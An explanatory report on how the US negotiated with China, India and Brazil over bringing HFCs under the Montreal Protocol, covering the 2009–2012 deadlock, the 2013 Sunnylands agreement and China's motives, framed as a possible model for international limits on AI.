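# US Diplomacy with China and India before the Kigali Amendment, and What It Suggests for Limits on AI

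## HFCs and the rules of the Montreal Protocol

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are synthetic gases used to carry heat in refrigerators and air conditioners and to expand insulating foam. They do not harm the ozone layer, but most of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires states to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In October 2016 its parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended it to HFCs. According to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat, HFCs are the first chemicals covered by the Protocol that do not themselves deplete ozone. The parties agreed on a phase-down, a scheduled reduction to a low remaining level, whereas most earlier controls aimed to eliminate the chemicals entirely.

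People who study AI governance look at the Kigali Amendment because governments used an ozone treaty to address a climate problem, after national leaders had made deals outside that treaty. These researchers ask whether limits on AI could be added to an existing treaty in the same way, and whether the United States and China would have to agree first.

### Why the Protocol spread HFCs

The Protocol's first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common as refrigerants and aerosol propellants. Some manufacturers replaced them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do a tenth to a fiftieth as much damage to ozone and which the parties regarded as a stopgap. Others switched to HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do practically no damage to ozone. UNEP's *HFCs* (2011), a synthesis of the science, reports that HFCs have no known natural source. The HFCs now in the air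 are therefore there because industry adopted them to comply with the Protocol. In 2010 refrigeration and air conditioning in buildings and industry made up about 55 percent of HFC use, air conditioning in vehicles 24 percent and foam 11 percent.

In 2007, the parties moved up the phase-out of HCFCs to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for use after those dates. Developing countries also had to stop increasing their HCFC use in 2013. The decision encouraged parties to choose replacements that do little harm to the climate, but did not require them to. HFCs were the obvious replacement, and demand for cooling was growing fastest in the countries that now had to switch.

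To compare one gas with another, negotiators convert each into its carbon dioxide equivalent. The conversion factor is the gas's global warming potential, which is the warming that a tonne of it causes over a set period, normally 100 years, divided by the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period. Scientists revise these values from time to time, so the parties wrote a fixed list into the treaty, which appears in UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the text adopted at Kigali. HFC-134a, long the usual refrigerant in cars, has a value of 1,430, so a kilogram of it counts as 1.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. HFC-125 has a value of 3,500 and HFC-32 has 675. The treaty's HFC limits are in carbon dioxide equivalent, so a country that replaces HFC-125 with the same weight of HFC-32 cuts that part of its total by about four-fifths.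 HFC-23, mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, has the highest value, 14,800. The amendment deals with it separately, by requiring producers to destroy it as far as practicable.

HFCs at first looked like an improvement on this scale. CFC-12, which HFC-134a replaced in cars, has a value of 10,900. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a review of the field's history, the urgent task was to replace the ozone-depleting gases, and the warming potential of HFCs seemed "low enough." Concern about the quantity of HFCs emerged later.

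### The projected stakes

In 2011 the warming effect of HFCs was still less than 1 percent of that of all other greenhouse gases combined, so the case for acting on them rested on projections. An early projection came from a 2009 study by Guus Velders, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, and colleagues from US agencies and the chemical company DuPont. According to SpaceNews, they found that by 2050 HFCs could contribute 7 to 12 percent as much to climate change as carbon dioxide.

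Two years later, UNEP projected annual HFC emissions of 3.5 to 8.8 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2050. IISD (2011), a Canadian research institute, compared that with global transport emissions at the time. The projected amount was also about equal to the cut in annual emissions that the Protocol had achieved between 1988 and 2010 by phasing out CFCs and other ozone-depleting gases that also warm the climate. Unchecked HFC growth could therefore cancel most of the treaty's unintended climate benefit.

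When the US and Chinese presidents first agreed to cooperate on HFCs, in June 2013, the White House warned in *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* that HFC emissions could grow to nearly 20 percent of carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. UNEP had estimated 7 to 19 percent if the world did little about carbon dioxide and emissions followed the standard scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its estimate rose to 18 to 45 percent if the world cut carbon dioxide emissions enough to stabilize the gas's concentration at 450 parts per million. The White House figure was thus near the top of the first range and near the bottom of the second.

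The White House also estimated that a global phase-down could avoid some 90 gigatonnes by 2050, about two years of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The Protocol's technical panel reached a similar figure in 2016, when it assessed the amendment that the United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks, gives the panel's estimates in its *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). The panel expected savings of about 10.7 gigatonnes from the developed countries' schedule and 75.9 from the developing countries', or 86.5 together. Nearly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore depended on developing countries such as China and India. The benefit also depended on the dates chosen, and the most and least ambitious of the four proposals then under discussion differed by more than 50 gigatonnes.

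Vincent Biruta, Rwanda's minister of natural resources, told the Kigali meeting that an ambitious amendment could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century. That figure is the best known, but it was the upper end of projections at the time, and the projections have since come down. Velders, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*, found that HFC emissions in 2017–2019 were about 20 percent lower than expected. They now project 0.28 to 0.44°C of warming from HFCs by 2100 with no controls, 0.14 to 0.31°C with the national policies in force by 2020, and about 0.04°C if every country also complies with the Kigali Amendment. By subtraction, the amendment would avoid roughly 0.1 to 0.27°C beyond what those national policies avoid. That is a large effect for one treaty amendment, but well below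 half a degree.

### Amendment, consensus and ratification

Every country in the world belonged to the Montreal Protocol by the time its parties took up HFCs. An amendment to the protocol would therefore reach all producers and users of HFCs through institutions that already worked, and every country could take part in negotiating it.

The treaty also suited HFCs because it limits production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports), whereas the UN climate convention deals with emissions. A government can count what a few chemical plants make and what crosses its borders much more easily than leaks from millions of appliances. UNEP considers the Protocol's method the better fit because substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs. However, the Kyoto Protocol, the climate convention's 1997 agreement on emissions, already covered HFCs, and opponents of an amendment argued that they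 should stay there.

The amendment procedure comes from the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985. Under UNEP's text of *Article 9*, any party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make "every effort" to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the amendment.

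No single state can formally veto an amendment. Countries have leverage because an amendment binds only those that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept it. If two-thirds of the parties had outvoted China and India, neither country would have had to make any cuts until it ratified the amendment. The proponents would have had an amendment without most of the reductions they wanted, and probably a good deal of ill will among parties that still had to make decisions together every year.

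The parties can use an easier procedure, called adjustment, to tighten the schedule for a chemical that the Protocol already controls. Adjustments take effect without ratification. The Protocol did not yet control HFCs, so the parties first had to add them by amendment.

The parties can set their own threshold for an amendment's entry into force, and at Kigali they chose only 20 ratifications. They also agreed to ban trade in HFCs with non-parties, which gives reluctant states a reason to join, but the ban could take effect no earlier than 2033 and only after 70 ratifications. A ban that distant seems unlikely to have persuaded a large country able to make its own refrigerants to join.

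### Article 5 parties and the Multilateral Fund

The Protocol divides its members into Article 5 parties, which are developing countries that used little of the first chemicals the treaty controlled, and non-Article 5 parties, which are the developed countries. According to UNEP's text of *Article 5*, a developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of those chemicals per person a year, either when it joined or at some point before 1999. Article 5 parties could originally delay their obligations by ten years, and later amendments have also given them later deadlines. The test takes no account of growth since the 1990s, so China, India and the Gulf states were all Article 5 parties in the HFC negotiations, despite the size of China's chemical industry.

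Article 5 also states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on financial cooperation and technology transfer. If an Article 5 party has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet a control because this support was inadequate, it can notify the secretariat. The next Meeting of the Parties, the yearly gathering at which members take decisions and adopt amendments, must then consider what to do. Until then, no one may start non-compliance proceedings over the matter. A developing country could therefore reasonably refuse to discuss dates until it had heard about funding.

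The money comes from the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's text of *Article 10* requires developed countries to pay into it according to the UN scale of assessments, and requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. These are the extra costs that a control causes, such as the cost of rebuilding a factory's production line for a different refrigerant. The parties decide which categories of cost count, which leaves a lot to negotiate. If they cannot reach consensus on the Fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, so neither group can impose its terms. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, an analysis of the Fund, calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations."

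The sums were large for the Fund, though modest for its donors. The parties had agreed to replenish the Fund with $507.5 million for 2015 to 2017. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the technical panel estimated the North American proposal would cost the Fund $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion by 2050, counting only the conversion of manufacturing. That equals 20 to 30 years of contributions at the 2015–2017 rate.

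### Contact groups

A proposal can stay on the agenda of a Meeting of the Parties for years without anyone negotiating it. Delegates speak for and against it in the full session, and the chair moves to the next item. Delegates negotiate the text in a contact group, a formal group that the meeting sets up for one subject.

UNEP's *Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* allow a meeting to set up whatever working groups it needs and to settle questions of procedure by simple majority. But the parties customarily decided these matters by consensus too, so a few objectors could stop an amendment well before any vote on it. The parties first considered an HFC amendment in 2009 but did not agree on a mandate for a contact group on managing HFCs until 2015.

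Such a group works slowly, negotiating over individual words. *MOP concludes with a hope to bring an amendment to phase down*, a report on the 2015 meeting in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, describes a text that delegates pieced together from insertions by the United States, the European Union, Saudi Arabia and the group's own conveners. One observer told the magazine that the word "adopted" had held up the talks by at least a few hours.

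### Baselines and freeze years

Much of the bargaining over HFCs concerned countries' baselines and freeze years. A country's baseline is the quantity from which its cuts are measured, and the parties calculate it mainly from the country's average HFC use in stated years. From the freeze year on, the country's production and consumption may not exceed that baseline. If a country's baseline is 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and its freeze year is 2028, it may use no more than 100 million tonnes in 2028, and a later cut of 10 percent lowers its limit to 90 million.

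The full formula adds an allowance for HCFCs, since countries still phasing them out would need HFCs in their place. The allowance is 65 percent of the HCFC baseline for Article 5 parties and 15 percent for most developed countries.

For a country whose HFC use is rising, the choice of baseline years can matter as much as the size of the cuts. UNEP estimates that world HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016. Setting the baseline four years later makes the HFC part of it 46 percent larger at 10 percent growth, and 75 percent larger at 15 percent. Every later limit is a percentage of the baseline, so it rises in proportion. A later freeze year also gives the country more time to grow before any limit applies. At Kigali, India and nine other hot countries obtained both a later baseline and a later freeze.

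## 2009 to 2012: the proposals that China, India and Brazil blocked

Two island states, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius, made the first formal proposal to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. They presented it in Geneva in July 2009, at the working group that prepares each Meeting of the Parties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–18 July 2009* (2009) describes a plan under which both developed and developing countries would cut HFC production and consumption on a fixed schedule, with special rules for HFC-23. The Multilateral Fund would also pay to destroy ozone-depleting gases left in equipment and stockpiles. Eight more island states had joined as sponsors by the end of the meeting.

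The United States had not yet taken a position. Its delegates were willing to discuss the proposal, but they called the pace of the cuts too "aggressive" and wanted a phase-down rather than a full phase-out, because some uses of HFCs had no substitute.

### The North American proposal

The United States, Canada and Mexico first made their own proposal in 2009. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 November 2009* (2009) shows that delegates debated the North American text at Port Ghalib, Egypt, that November, and that the United States withdrew it before the meeting ended. The Bulletin's short history of the talks, printed in 2016, mentions only the islands' proposal for 2009 and first lists the North American one under 2010, probably because the three countries submitted a proposal again that year.

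The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, later outlined the plan in *US-China Agreement on Super Climate Pollutant Could Make an Important Dent*. Developed countries would start cutting first, and developing countries would follow several years later. Developed countries would help pay for the developing countries' transition through the Multilateral Fund. NRDC expected the islands' proposal to save about as much as this plan.

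Earlier rounds of controls under the Montreal Protocol had the same features, but an obligation to limit HFCs would have been new for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol set no binding limits on their emissions, and IISD noted that an HFC amendment might give them their first reduction target for a greenhouse gas that does not deplete ozone.

### Four years of meetings

At Port Ghalib, a contact group discussed the North American proposal only from a "conceptual viewpoint", so that nobody had to negotiate the text. The United States withdrew the amendment and then offered language on HFCs for an ordinary decision about replacing HCFCs. Delegates argued over that language for two more days before accepting a compromise from Egypt's environment minister, who replaced every mention of HFCs with "environmentally sound alternatives".

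The proponents made less progress in Bangkok in 2010. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–12 November 2010* (2010), Venezuela opposed forming a contact group, and Brazil and China would accept only informal consultations. The chairs sent the proposals to an informal group, where the United States briefly introduced its text and several parties objected to discussing it. IISD reported that the working group also failed to agree on a contact group in August 2011.

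In Bali that November, India tried to remove the proposals from the agenda, with support from China and Brazil. The chair kept them on the agenda for a "timed discussion". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 November 2011* (2011) lists 22 delegations that spoke in favor of a contact group, including the European Union. Argentina, Venezuela, China and India spoke against it, and the chair concluded that there was no agreement. On the last day, India objected to a sentence in the meeting's report saying that "many" parties had supported discussing the US proposal, and the parties changed "many" to "some".

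The 2012 meeting in Geneva ended without agreement on an amendment or a separate draft decision about HFC-23. The proponents were therefore in a weaker procedural position than in July 2009, when a contact group discussed the choice of gases, baselines and reduction steps.

### More than 100 supporters

Support grew even though the negotiations made no progress. At Port Ghalib, 37 parties backed a declaration on HFCs. In Bangkok, 91 signed a broader, US-led declaration, and the number had risen to 107 by the Bali meeting. The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD) campaigned for an amendment. Its *Island Effort to Slow Sea Level Rise Blocked at Bali Montreal Protocol* (2011) reports 108 supporters at the Bali meeting, which 127 parties attended. By June 2013, the figure usually given was more than 110.

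These numbers probably overstate the support for an amendment. The signatories of the Bangkok declaration said they intended to pursue further action under the Protocol towards sound alternatives to HCFCs and CFCs. A government could endorse that without accepting limits on HFCs. Some of the support was also weak. Bahrain, for example, expressed interest in backing an amendment in 2010 but objected to one in 2011.

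Even so, if the 108 parties IGSD counted had all been in Bali and voted for an amendment, they would have made up 85 percent of the parties there, far more than the two-thirds the treaty requires. They did not force a vote, which could not have bound China or India anyway.

### The objection that HFCs belonged in the climate treaties

India relied mainly on a legal argument. Its delegates said in July 2009 that HFCs do not deplete ozone and that the Kyoto Protocol already covered them. They argued that moving HFCs to the Montreal Protocol would change that treaty's purpose and undermine the climate agreements. China also wanted to handle HFCs with the other greenhouse gases, as did Brazil in 2010.

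India was right about what the Protocol covered at the time, but parties can amend a treaty to change what it covers. The proponents' legal reply was not very strong either. The United States cited a clause of the Vienna Convention about preventing harm from changes to the ozone layer, which HFCs hardly affect. Micronesia made a better argument in Bali, that the Protocol's own phase-out of HCFCs was driving the growth in HFCs. The parties could also limit HFC production under the Protocol and keep counting emissions under the climate treaty.

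The choice of treaty affected which countries would have to make cuts. In the July 2009 talks, China suggested that a phase-down should apply only to developed countries, which was roughly how Kyoto worked. China and India also earned money from Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, under which developed countries could buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing ones. About 1 percent of these projects destroyed HFC-23, and they generated a quarter of the credits. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that this income far exceeded the profit from making HCFCs.

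That income gives an obvious motive for resisting controls on HFC-23. In 2011 India, China and Brazil all said that even a separate decision on it fell outside the Protocol, although the gas comes from making a chemical that the Protocol does control. The credits explain much less of the opposition to controls on the refrigerants that made up most HFC use. They also do not explain Brazil's position well, since Brazil had warned in 2009 that credits for destroying HFCs could create perverse incentives.

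There is some evidence that India did not want to deal with HFCs in either the ozone talks or the climate talks. During the Port Ghalib meeting, climate negotiators were in Barcelona preparing for the UN conference in Copenhagen that December. Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions reports that India told them not to discuss HFCs because the ozone meeting was already doing so. IGSD made a similar accusation against both India and China in 2011, but it was campaigning for the other side.

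But countries could prefer the climate treaties for reasons other than delay. The European Union also preferred them in July 2009, apparently because it wanted to be able to include HFC cuts in a deal in Copenhagen. It had begun to change its mind by November, when it suggested that the Montreal Protocol could carry out a global phase-down, with discussions to start after Copenhagen.

The case for waiting became much weaker after the Copenhagen conference ended without a binding treaty. Georgia's delegate argued in Bali that climate negotiators had too many other problems to concentrate on HFCs. By 2013 governments were working on a new climate agreement, but it was not due to take effect until 2020 (Hart 2013, *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*).

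### The objection that substitutes were not ready

Chinese delegates complained that the price and availability of substitutes were uncertain. Brazil said in 2009 that some substitutes were costly, and wanted to complete the HCFC phase-out, due in 2030 for developing countries, before looking for alternatives. Malaysia said that many uses had no alternative, and Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Yemen doubted that replacements would work in very hot climates.

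Developing countries also had reason to worry about who would sell the new refrigerants. Hart names DuPont and Honeywell of the United States and Daikin of Japan as the main producers of replacement chemicals. A quick phase-down would have favored these companies over Chinese manufacturers, which were still expanding their HFC plants.

The technical evidence supported part of this objection. According to NRDC, the Protocol's technical panel had identified existing or emerging technology that could economically replace HFCs in almost every use. Foam makers in developed countries were already switching to hydrocarbons in 2009. But the US Environmental Protection Agency expected some alternatives to take a few more years, and the parties still knew too little about using alternatives in hot climates, which they asked the panel to study in 2011.

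These gaps were good reasons for a long schedule and exemptions in hot countries. But the parties could agree on such terms only by negotiating, and China and India refused to negotiate.

### The objection that money was not assured

Developing countries had accepted the faster HCFC phase-out in 2007 partly because the decision referred to stable and sufficient funding. By 2009 several of them were disappointed with the Multilateral Fund and feared that work on HFCs would take money from the HCFC phase-out.

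The Bali meeting gave them better grounds for this. The technical panel estimated that the Fund needed $460 million to $540 million for 2012 to 2014. Donors, citing the state of their economies, wanted to limit the total to $400 million. The parties settled on $450 million, $40 million less than for the previous three years. India warned that it would abandon the faster HCFC phase-out if the money fell short. Brazil said it was not ready to take on new commitments in these circumstances.

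This was the most justified of the objections. The United States and its partners were asking for a new obligation in the same week that donors kept the Fund below the panel's lowest estimate. The proponents' answer was that the Fund pays the extra costs of controls, so an amendment was the way to get money for HFCs. Without one, the Fund offered only a small premium, in some sectors, for choosing gases that do less harm to the climate. But developing countries wanted assurances before they negotiated, and donors could hardly name a sum before they knew the schedule.

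### Whether the three countries moved

India's position hardly changed. It opposed discussing the elements of a phase-down in July 2009, and two years later it tried to take the subject off the agenda.

China was a little more flexible, at least in tone. Its delegates commented on baselines in 2009 while insisting they were only exchanging information, and in 2011 they called for more cooperation between the ozone and climate treaties. But they still opposed a contact group, and Chinese industry representatives spoke against a phase-down in 2011 and 2012. Hart writes that policy inside China was gradually shifting during these years, though there was little sign of it at the meetings.

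Brazil's position is harder to interpret. In 2009 it called an amendment premature, which left room for one later. In 2010 it proposed a study of the gases likely to replace HCFCs, then suggested postponing the matter when the group could not agree. In Bali it first supported India's attempt to delete the agenda item, yet Earth Negotiations Bulletin also lists it among the delegations that favored a contact group. Brazil may have accepted a discussion once the item stayed on the agenda, or the bulletin may be wrong. Radhakrishnan's *Montreal Protocol Meeting (MOP 25)* still listed Brazil among the opponents of a contact group in October 2013, so any change did not last.

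Other governments changed their positions more. In 2009 Colombia wanted the Protocol to concentrate on ozone-depleting gases, but in 2011 it supported a contact group. Kuwait and Egypt were hesitant at first but later backed the Bangkok declaration.

Some delegates in Bali concluded that the proponents needed to take the dispute to a higher political level, as had been necessary for the faster HCFC phase-out. Many hoped high-level talks would start before the 2012 meeting. Campaigners had complained from the beginning that there were no such talks. Inside Climate News' *Failure of ‘Super Greenhouse Gas’ Deal Raises Stakes in Copenhagen* (2009) quotes two observers, including IGSD's president, Durwood Zaelke, who said that neither President Obama nor Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had made the "handful of phone calls" the amendment needed. India and China held out so firmly over the next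 three years that a few calls would probably not have been enough.

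## June 2013: the Sunnylands agreement and why China moved

The high-level talks that campaigners had wanted since 2009 began in the spring of 2013. On April 13, while the new US secretary of state, John Kerry, was visiting Beijing, the two governments issued a statement on climate change, which China Daily printed in full as *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013). They set up a working group led by Todd Stern, the US special envoy for climate change, and Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that also ran climate policy. The group had to report to a meeting of senior officials that summer. Its subjects included technology, conservation and renewable energy. The statement does not mention HFCs or the Montreal Protocol.

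Eight weeks later, on June 8, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, an estate in the California desert, and agreed on one sentence about HFCs. It was the first leaders' deal on HFCs, meaning a joint commitment that two heads of state made outside the treaty body that would have to act on it.

### Preparing the agreement

According to Inquirer News' *US-China climate deal was long in the works* (2013), an unnamed US official said that Kerry's visit had set the process in motion. The White House announced the presidents' meeting on May 20 in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on a Meeting* (2013). Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, then spent May 26 to 28 in Beijing preparing for it. The people he met included Xi and a vice chairman of the NDRC other than Xie, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden on the National Security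 Advisor’s Trip* (2013). Stern was in Beijing at the end of that week, and on May 31 he and Xie called their talks productive but gave no details.

In Georgetown University's podcast interview *Todd Stern* (2019), Stern said that he began the negotiation with Xie in Beijing and that they continued by phone for "a couple of weeks". The official who spoke to Inquirer News described video conferences and calls during the week before the summit. That account fits the dates better, since May 31 and June 8 are only eight days apart.

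The negotiation was short, and Donilon told reporters that the two sides had done most of the work before the presidents met (Holland and Eckert, 2013, *U.S., China Agree To Reduce Use of Hydrofluorocarbons*). They had also kept the talks quiet. On June 5, Democratic senators were still writing to ask Obama to raise HFCs with Xi and seek his support for the North American proposal (Colman, 2013).

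### What the sentence committed them to

The agreement is a single sentence of 59 words, which the White House published inside a longer statement of its own.

The agreement begins with a promise to "work together and with other countries", which was new because Chinese delegates had spent four years opposing even a contact group on HFCs. But Xi did not promise to act ahead of India and Brazil, or to do anything for the United States alone, and that probably mattered to him. David Doniger of NRDC told Inquirer News that China, India and Brazil seemed to have been "sticking together". Stern told Georgetown University that in 2014 he doubted whether China would want to announce climate targets jointly with the United States, given its ties to other developing countries.

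Under the agreement, the two countries would work through "multilateral approaches" that "include" the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol was therefore only one possible route, and Chinese officials could keep arguing for the climate treaties as another. In its own summary, the White House changed the emphasis by putting the Protocol first and "other forms of multilateral cooperation" last.

The next phrase is about using the Protocol's "expertise and institutions". Stephen Andersen, who had co-chaired the Protocol's technical panel, listed these in IGSD's *China and the United States Pledge to Use the Strengths* (2013). They included the secretariat, the scientific and technical panels, the Multilateral Fund, the agencies that carry out its projects, and each country's ozone office. With this phrase, the United States gained China's acceptance that the ozone treaty had a role in dealing with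 gases that do not deplete ozone, and China gained an implicit reference to the Fund. But a government could let all these bodies study and pay for substitutes without accepting any new limits.

The most valuable wording for the United States was probably the aim to "phase down the production and consumption of HFCs". Only the Montreal Protocol worked by limiting production and consumption, so once China had accepted this aim, it would have been hard to name another treaty that could achieve it. However, the sentence does not specify which countries would have to cut production. China had suggested in 2009 that only developed countries should phase down HFCs, and its delegates could have repeated this after Sunnylands without contradicting the text.

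Finally, HFCs would stay "within the scope of" the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) and of the Kyoto Protocol's provisions "for accounting and reporting of emissions". This addressed the complaint that moving HFCs to the ozone treaty would undermine the climate agreements. Hart thinks this term was the only way to get the NDRC's consent, because the NDRC represented China in the climate talks. The United States conceded very little, since the North American proposal already left the climate treaties' reporting rules unchanged.

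This clause is ambiguous, perhaps usefully. If the words about accounting and reporting apply to the whole clause, HFCs stay in the climate treaties only as figures that governments must report. If they apply only to the Kyoto Protocol, HFCs remain fully subject to the convention, including its division between developed and developing countries. American negotiators could read it the first way and Chinese negotiators the second.

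### What was missing

The sentence sets no baseline, freeze year or reduction, and promises no money. Pacific Climate Change Portal's *U.S., China win praise for agreement on removing 'super' global warming gases* (2013) noted that the presidents had set no targets and taken no legally binding measures. The sentence also doesn't mention an amendment, though the Protocol could not limit HFCs without one. The senators had asked for Xi's support for the North American proposal, but Obama did not get it in writing. The presidents first used the word "amendment" in a second agreement, on September 6.

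This was easy to miss at the time, because the White House described the North American amendment in the same statement, a few paragraphs below the agreed text. Even specialists confused the two. NRDC's *U.S.-China Breakthrough on Curbing Super Greenhouse Gases Called HFCs* carries a correction separating what the two countries had agreed from what the White House had said about it.

Supporters expected fast results. NRDC thought governments might complete a deal at the Protocol's annual meeting that October. Andersen, writing for IGSD, expected hard negotiating but said a phase-down was now "all but inevitable". Hart was also enthusiastic, but her reading was closer to the agreement's text. She pointed out that nobody knew whether China would support the North American proposal, offer its own, or go to another forum, and she expected China to ask for more money in return for an amendment.

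A decade later, the US and Chinese climate envoys met at the same estate and set out a much wider program in the similarly named *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023). Only one of its 25 paragraphs concerns HFCs. In it the two countries say they intend to cooperate under the Kigali Amendment and commit to efficiency standards for cooling equipment. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern says methane is the important part of the statement. IGSD's *U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement Shows Renewed U.S.-China Climate Commitment Ahead of COP 28* treats the two documents as one "Sunnylands legacy", but the 2023 statement played no part in bringing HFCs into the Protocol, because the Kigali Amendment had already done so.

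### The chemical companies and the ministries

Hart gives the fullest account of why China changed its position. She was an analyst at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Obama administration, and Stern had once been a fellow there. She published her account four days after the summit, drawing on Chinese government documents and what people in China's chemical industry were saying. In her view, China's objections at the ozone meetings had less to do with law or technology than with its chemical companies, which no agency in Beijing could overrule.

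After China agreed to give up HCFCs, its state-owned chemical companies invested heavily in HFCs as replacements. One of them, Sinochem Lantian, came to dominate the Chinese market for HFC-134a, the refrigerant used in cars. Its net profits from that gas and other substitutes rose 48 percent between 2010 and 2011, and it was still building plants in 2013. According to Hart, companies cannot convert such plants to make other compounds, so an early freeze would have left them with plants they could not fully use. The industry's trade association regularly attended the ozone meetings, and the big companies sent their own representatives.

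The Ministry of Environmental Protection led China's delegations to those meetings. It could negotiate limits under the Protocol, but it had no authority over HFCs at home, where they counted as greenhouse gases. It also ranked too low to take on the state companies. The NDRC had both the authority and the rank. Its officials attended the ozone talks but generally opposed dealing with a climate problem in a forum where another agency was in charge.

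When Chinese delegates insisted that HFCs belonged in the climate treaties, they were also defending the division of work between agencies in Beijing. That division also explains why the clause on the climate convention mattered so much to China, although it changed little in practice.

### What had changed by 2013

Hart points to two changes, the first in China's export markets. The United States, Japan and Europe were all discussing restrictions on HFCs, and Chinese air conditioner manufacturers would have to meet them whatever their own government did. A common international schedule would be easier to plan for than a different rule in each market. Andersen similarly wrote for IGSD that coordinated schedules would avoid "a patchwork of trade barriers".

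The air-conditioner makers Gree and Midea were already developing models that used propane or HFC-32, according to NRDC's *Why Phasing Down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol is Good for China*. HFC-32 is itself an HFC, but its low global warming potential would let manufacturers keep using it for longer under a phase-down. The chemical companies had much less reason to welcome limits. Hart expected them to invest in other refrigerants only once they believed a global phase-down was inevitable.

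Second, the NDRC began to regulate HFCs as a climate problem. In a plan for controlling greenhouse gases published in December 2011, China's cabinet told the agency to do more about HFC emissions. By early 2013 the NDRC was counting these emissions when it decided which technologies were low-carbon and therefore qualified for subsidies. The environment ministry had long treated HFCs as "green" chemicals in its programs because HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer. Industry experts also said the NDRC had recently warned chemical companies that it would not tolerate a refusal to discuss a phase-down.

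Xie knew both treaties. Before joining the NDRC, he ran the environment ministry, where he took part in the ozone negotiations and oversaw China's phase-out of earlier chemicals. UNEP gave him its Sasakawa Prize partly for that work. Hart thinks Xie's experience had "a lot to do with" the agreement. Stern told Georgetown University that he and Xie became close friends and visited each other's hometowns.

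All this explains how China could agree to a phase-down despite its chemical industry, but it explains less well why China did so in June 2013. Xie already had the climate portfolio at the NDRC when Stern first met him in March 2009, and the two had been in regular contact since. The cabinet's instruction was 18 months old by the time of the summit, and Chinese industry representatives had objected to even considering a phase-down as late as July 2012. The change seems to be that Stern and Xie used their regular contact to negotiate about HFCs, with a presidential meeting as the deadline. This moved the issue from the ministry that led the ozone delegation to an agency that could overrule the companies.

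The evidence for this is mostly American. Neither Hart nor Stern quotes a Chinese official on why Xi agreed.

### Money from the Multilateral Fund

Inquirer News gave a simpler explanation: China joined when joining became more profitable than holding out. This explanation rests on two events in the last days of April 2013, an award from the Multilateral Fund and the end of European demand for HFC-23 credits. The order of events matters in judging it.

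| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2011 | EU governments decide to stop accepting HFC-23 credits after April 2013 |
| July 2011 | The Multilateral Fund grants China $265 million for cuts in HCFCs |
| November 2011 | China opposes a contact group on HFCs in Bali |
| December 2011 | China's cabinet publishes its instruction to the NDRC on HFC emissions |
| July 2012 | Chinese industry representatives object to any consideration of an HFC phase-down under the Protocol |
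| March 2013 | Xi becomes president |
| April 13, 2013 | The United States and China set up the working group under Stern and Xie |
| April 23, 2013 | UNEP announces up to $380 million for closing China's HCFC production |
| April 30, 2013 | Last day on which European companies can use HFC-23 credits |
| June 8, 2013 | Obama and Xi agree on HFCs at Sunnylands |

The award of up to $385 million was for closing Chinese factories that made HCFCs, the older gases that China already had to give up, as UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) makes clear. Inquirer News mistakenly reported that it would pay Chinese companies to bring in alternatives to HFCs. China would receive $95 million over the first four years, and the Fund would verify its progress before paying more. In return, China would dismantle the plants and make sure that no company receiving money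 switched to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the Protocol does not limit. The World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant* (2013) puts the cut in this first stage at 47,000 tonnes, or 10 percent, by 2015.

None of this gave China a direct reason to limit HFCs. If anything, closing HCFC plants would have increased demand for HFCs as replacements. Even on HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, China promised only its "best efforts", according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation*.

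An earlier grant is also evidence against this explanation. IISD reported that in July 2011 the Fund granted China $265 million to cut HCFCs by 2015, which was more per year than the 2013 award, which averages about $22 million a year up to 2030. Yet four months after the 2011 grant, China spoke against a contact group in Bali.

The 2013 award could still have helped indirectly. The low replenishment agreed in Bali had given developing countries reason to doubt the Fund, but UNEP described the new project as potentially the largest the Fund had ever approved. The award also paid for shutting down production, and owners of HFC plants would one day need the same kind of funding. Chinese officials may have concluded that the Fund would provide it, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

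### The end of the HFC-23 credits

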